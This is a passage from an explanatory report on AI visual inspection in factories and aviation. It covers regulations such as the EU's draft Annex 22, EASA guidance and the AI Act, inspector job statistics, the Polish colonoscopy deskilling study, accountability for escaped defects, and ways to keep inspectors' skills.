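In the US, makers then inspect a sample of the accepted containers. Under the usual plan for a batch of 10,000, they inspect 200 containers and pass the batch if no more than three contain particles. This sample can't replace the full inspection, because a batch with particles in 1 percent of its containers would pass about 86 percent of the time without any earlier inspection.

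The European Commission published a draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The terms described here may have changed since then, so manufacturers may want to check the current text. For uses that affect patient safety or product quality, the draft allows only models that stay fixed in operation and always give the same output for the same input. It would rule out a model that keeps learning from inspectors' marks during use, but not one that engineers retrain and retest before release.

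The draft's central requirement is that a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a maker first has to know its inspectors' error rates. On the example line, the model would meet the requirement for missed defects, because it would miss five a day while the inspectors miss 20. But if it rejected every part it flagged, it would wrongly reject 495 good parts a day, compared with the inspectors' 198. The maker would then have to improve the model or keep people reviewing the parts it flags.

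Human review doesn't exempt a model from this. If a maker tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft calls for records of that person's work and, depending on the risk, a check of every output. On a line with review-only inspection, checking every output would mean inspecting the 9,410 parts a day that the model doesn't flag. The maker would lose most of the labour saving, so testing the model thoroughly would cost less.

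### Aircraft

Aviation regulators have not set a general error rate that would let a model replace an inspector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much people remain involved. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with one, and Level 3 systems decide and act with little or no human involvement. The paper's detailed guidance covers only the first two levels.

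A system's level should depend on whether a person looks at the images it doesn't flag. Software that highlights possible cracks for an inspector would fit Level 1. A system that cleared images without showing them to anyone would be harder to place there, even if a person signed the final report.

Whether an airline can use cameras or drones for an inspection usually depends on whether the approved maintenance procedure allows them. US rules require mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or others acceptable to the FAA, and EU maintenance organisations also work from approved data. To replace a close inspection with drone photographs, an airline needs a procedure that covers that inspection on that aircraft, even if the photographs are clear. An authorised person still has to release the aircraft for flight.

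An aviation approval differs from both the railway and the drug rules because it is tied to a particular task. The railway waiver covers any line that meets its conditions. Tying approval to one task limits the damage from a bad decision, but evidence from that task may not help with approval for the next.

### The EU's AI and machinery laws

Most factory inspection models probably fall outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. One way AI can fall into that category is by serving as a safety component of a product that EU product law already requires an independent body to assess. A model that looks for scratches on finished parts is not a component of those parts. The system could be classed as high-risk if it also stopped a machine to protect workers.

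The second route is a list of sensitive uses, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An inspection system that only judges parts does not do this, but a plant might unintentionally bring its system under the list by also using it to score each inspector on seeded defects and recommend who should get which work.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require a comparison with the inspectors the system replaces. A line where people review only the items the model flags could meet these requirements and still let every unflagged defect through.

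These duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. A camera that only sorts good parts from bad performs no safety function, so it would not make the assessment necessary, even if it missed many defects.

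## What happens to inspectors' jobs and skills

Most rules on inspection are about defects and leave employers to decide what happens to the inspectors. On the example line, a model can take over most of the hours that people spend inspecting. It also changes which parts they see:

| Arrangement | What people mostly do | Inspection time per day | Defective parts they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Search and judge every part | 14 hours | 100 a day |
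| People review only the flags | Confirm or dismiss each flag | 49 minutes | 95 a day |
| The model judges the clear cases alone | Judge borderline and unfamiliar parts | 52 minutes | 24 a day |
| The model judges every part | Audit 300 of the parts it accepts | 25 minutes | One every six days |

The third row uses the thresholds of 0.0066 and 0.25. All the times assume five seconds a part, which is probably too short for borderline cases. If people also search the unflagged parts, they save no time.

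Inspectors spend some of the saved time on new tasks, such as outlining defects for training data and settling disagreements. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Quality Control Inspectors*, inspectors who monitor automated vision systems check the equipment, review its output and inspect random products. Oppermann and colleagues, who held workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers over two years, expect people to spend more time correcting production and refining the inspection criteria. They also warn that inspectors could become mere assistants to the AI.

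The new tasks need far fewer people. Four lines like the example need ten inspectors if people search every part. If they review only the flags, each line takes about 76 minutes of work a day, including the audit and the seeded parts, so one person could cover all four in about five hours. Silverline's pilot station went from three operators to one.

### Claims that inspectors are freed for better work

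Employers often say that automation frees people for more valuable work. US railroads say this about track inspectors, while one rail union calls the same change a business decision. GE Aerospace's inspectors can do another job while robots scan a disk, but the company has not said what that job is.

At Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, robots carrying cameras inspect partly built cars, while people still look for burrs and damaged trim. In Hindustan Times' *America’s Newest Auto Plant Is Full of Robots*, chief executive José Muñoz says the company is trying to "maximize human potential". Salem Elzway, who is writing a history of industrial robots, thinks workers are right to worry and expects more automation whenever people become more expensive or less compliant. Hyundai has promised to employ 8,500 people at the site by 2031 in return for $2 billion in state incentives, so its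 hiring is poor evidence of what automation does to jobs.

Comparing pay is one way to check whether inspectors' new work is better. The median US inspector earned $48,570 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with $47,040 in other production jobs. Industrial engineering technicians earned $66,120, but they typically need an associate's degree. An inspector who moves to an assembly station may earn slightly less, and one who wants to become a technician may need more schooling. An employer could support a claim that the new work is better by listing its inspectors before the change and publishing their jobs and pay a year later.

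### GE Appliances

GE Appliances uses AI-powered cameras and sensors throughout its cooker plant in LaFayette, Georgia. When a camera detects a mistake, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music, often AC/DC, to call people over (NPR, *'It can outthink me'*, 2026). Stopping a whole assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute.

Bill Good, GE Appliances' head of manufacturing, told NPR that he doesn't see AI replacing "large populations of humans" in the foreseeable future. He argues that efficiency lets the company compete with factories in lower-wage countries. The plant has added 600 jobs, which its manager calls "high-quality" in a company release quoted in PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*.

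Those jobs can't be attributed to the cameras. They came with a $180 million expansion that increased the plant's capacity and tripled its use of robots, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *GE Appliances’ $3B U.S. manufacturing investment will boost Georgia factory* (2025). The company was also moving gas range production there from Mexico at a time of new US tariffs. Even if the cameras had replaced every inspector at the plant, total employment could still have risen.

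NPR quotes only managers and does not give the number of inspectors before or after the cameras arrived. The company also uses AI to plan staffing, and it moves people to other tasks when one area needs fewer workers. This keeps them employed, but the new tasks aren't necessarily better.

### Employment figures

The United States had about 602,000 quality inspector jobs in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number will grow 3 percent, to 617,200, by 2035, about the same rate as for all occupations. The bureau expects scanners and other automation to reduce demand for some inspectors, but people to keep testing things like taste and texture.

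An earlier projection was far too low. Zilberman (2019), in *Safety First! Projected growth in safety inspection occupations 2016–26*, reported that automation would reduce inspectors' jobs from 520,700 in 2016 to 465,200 in 2026. The 2025 count is about 137,000 higher than the 2026 forecast, a gap nine times the growth the bureau now projects for the next ten years. Changes in how the bureau classifies or counts jobs might explain part of the gap.

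A separate household survey, which counts only full-time employees, shows large swings. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, includes these figures:

| Year | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 831,000 |
| 2005 | 618,000 |
| 2008 | 711,000 |
| 2009 | 531,000 |
| 2018 | 756,000 |
| 2024 | 723,000 |
| 2025 | 655,000 |

The drop of 68,000 in 2025 is the largest since the recession of 2009. It could be an early effect of inspection models, but US manufacturing was also losing jobs that summer, and survey estimates for a single occupation vary by chance. The 2009 drop was more than twice as large and came before modern image-recognition models.

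These figures can't isolate the effect of inspection models because they don't record which employers use the models. If plants with a tenth of all inspectors' jobs cut their inspection work by 90 percent, about 54,000 jobs would disappear. That loss would be smaller than the household survey's change in 2025, and rising output elsewhere could hide it completely. A better study would track output and the number of inspectors at plants that install a model and at similar plants that don't.

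Official projections don't settle what will happen to inspectors' jobs either. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, because it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries. The bureau's new ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI are even less useful for inspectors. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, most of the underlying measures concern language models, and the ratings are not forecasts of job losses.

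### Doctors who worked with AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on doctors used it or not depending on the date of the examination.

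The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were specialists with an average of 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
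| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop in adenomas found per examination was not statistically significant. The figures for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, show no decline, but there were too few of these adenomas to rule out a large decline.

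Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so the detection rate, like a factory's reject rate, could fall because doctors missed more or because fewer patients had adenomas. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends over time as possible explanations. But the share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised the rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

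Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors searched while withdrawing the camera. Shorter searches could have lowered detection without any loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice would also be unlikely to lose much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks. In an eye-tracking study that Zhou describes, viewers' gaze covered less distance when the software was on. Misplaced boxes similarly shortened people's searches in the chocolate-mould experiments. This habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

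The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure skill, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes it.

None of the factory studies described so far tested the same inspectors without a model's help both before and after months of working with one. Oppermann and colleagues name skill loss as a risk in manufacturing but do not measure it.

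If the example line's inspectors lost the same proportion of their detection rate as the Polish doctors, they would catch about 63 defective parts a day without the model instead of 80. The study's confidence interval gives a range of about 50 to 76. This loss matters most when the plant considers switching the model off. If the model had deteriorated and missed 30 parts a day, it would be worth replacing with the original inspectors, who miss 20. But if the inspectors now miss 37, it would be safer to keep the model running while someone repairs it.

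A plant should measure how well its inspectors work unaided before it introduces the model. If it first measures this a year later, any loss of skill in the meantime will make the model look better by comparison.

### Learning without the easy parts

Even if experienced inspectors keep their skills, new inspectors may never acquire them. People learn to judge a doubtful scratch partly by seeing hundreds of obvious ones, and the model now handles those. On the example line, each of three inspectors used to see about 33 defective parts a day, while someone who only audits parts the model accepts would see about 40 a year.

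New inspectors in the US typically need no experience and get up to a year of on-the-job training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When a plant uses a model to inspect the ordinary parts, new inspectors have less work to train on, and the parts still sent to people are the ones beginners are least able to judge.

The shortage may take years to appear. The bureau expects about 66,700 openings for inspectors a year, or about 11 percent of the workforce, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If experienced inspectors leave at the same rate, half of them will be gone in about six years. A fallback plan that worked when the plant installed its model could later fail because nobody still there has inspected a whole day's production.

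### Who answers for an escape

A customer who receives a defective part will hold the plant responsible, whether a person or a model inspected it. People inside the plant may be tempted to blame the last person who could have stopped the part. That person may be a reviewer who had two seconds to judge the model's flag.

The plant has a reason to set such a pace, since one person can cover seven lines at two seconds a flag instead of four at five seconds. But if rushing lowers the confirmation rate from 90 to 80 percent, each line lets through 9.5 more defective parts a day. At 500 euros per escaped part, the plant loses 4,750 euros a day on each line to save half an hour of one person's time.

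Responsibility should go to whoever controlled the cause:

| How the defective part got through | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The model did not flag it | The managers who approved the model and its threshold |
| The model highlighted the wrong place | The engineer who approved the review screen |
| A reviewer dismissed the flag at the pace used in testing | The reviewer, with training as the first response |
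| A reviewer dismissed the flag at a faster pace | The manager who set the pace |

To apply this, the plant needs to record what the screen showed, how long the reviewer looked at it and how many parts were waiting, because a log of verdicts would show only that the reviewer accepted the part.

A single mistake is also weak evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who confirms 90 percent of true flags will dismiss about 190 of them in 20 working days. Before blaming anyone, the plant can show the same image to several other reviewers at the same pace. If most of them also dismiss the flag, disciplining one reviewer won't prevent the next escape.

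### When cameras record workers' mistakes

A camera that checks assembled products also records the mistakes of the people who assemble them. NPR reports that managers at GE Appliances can see how each plant, and each workstation in it, is running. It does not say whether the company connects this data to named workers, but any manager with a shift roster could do so.

The number of parts the model flags is a poor measure of a worker's performance. Suppose ten people each assemble 1,000 of the example line's parts a day, and an average worker makes ten mistakes. The model would flag about 59 of that worker's parts, almost 50 of them good. Someone who made half as many mistakes would still have about 54 parts flagged, only 8 percent fewer. Glare at one station could easily produce a bigger difference. Counting only confirmed defects would be fairer, but a worn tool or a faulty delivery can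 also cause defects.

Inspectors face similar monitoring when managers use seeded defects to measure each person's detection rate. If managers punish misses, inspectors can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. On the example line, if unaided inspectors rejected enough doubtful parts to catch 95 defective ones instead of 80, they would also reject about 850 more good parts a day.

A plant can reduce these problems by agreeing with workers in advance on what it will use the recordings for, who can see them and how someone can challenge a result.

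### Ways to keep inspection skills

The Decoder reports that after the Polish study, experts called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI. Practice is sensible but may not be enough, because the doctors in the study still performed an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations.

Feedback may make practice more useful. On the example line, an inspector who works unaided for an hour a week sees 720 parts, about seven of them defective. Adding 20 seeded defects each week, and revealing each one after the inspector has judged the part, would show inspectors what they had missed. After ten weeks, the 200 seeded defects would be enough to estimate each inspector's detection rate to within about six percentage points, and so to notice a fall from 80 to 63 percent. The laboratory evidence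 for seeding with feedback doesn't show whether it preserves inspectors' skills over years of factory work.

Stored defects can give beginners the experience that the line no longer provides. A trainee who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 images, half of them showing defects, sees 500 defects in just over eight hours. That is more than an auditor on the example line would see in 12 years. Further practice should use a realistic defect rate, since the rate affects how readily people reject parts. The plant should keep rejected parts as well as pictures, since inspectors find some scratches by touch. Hyundai's trainees at a state-funded centre check a finished car for scratches and uneven door gaps, according to the Hindustan Times. This example shows that such training is practical, but not how well it works.

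Oppermann and colleagues recommend giving people clearly defined roles. They also recommend recording the knowledge that experienced inspectors use but don't put into words, so that people can consult it directly instead of leaving it to the AI. They suggest adapting training to each person's expertise so that experts don't have to read the same explanations repeatedly. They based these proposals on workshops, interviews and reading, and have not yet tested them.

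Inspectors should have a say in the system's design because they know which reflections look like cracks and how long a doubtful part takes to judge. Several of Silverline's operators felt less involved after the change, and the operators might also trust a system more if they had helped set it up. A plant with two similar lines could test this by letting inspectors choose the screen layout and review pace on one, then comparing missed defects, false rejects and staff turnover after six months.
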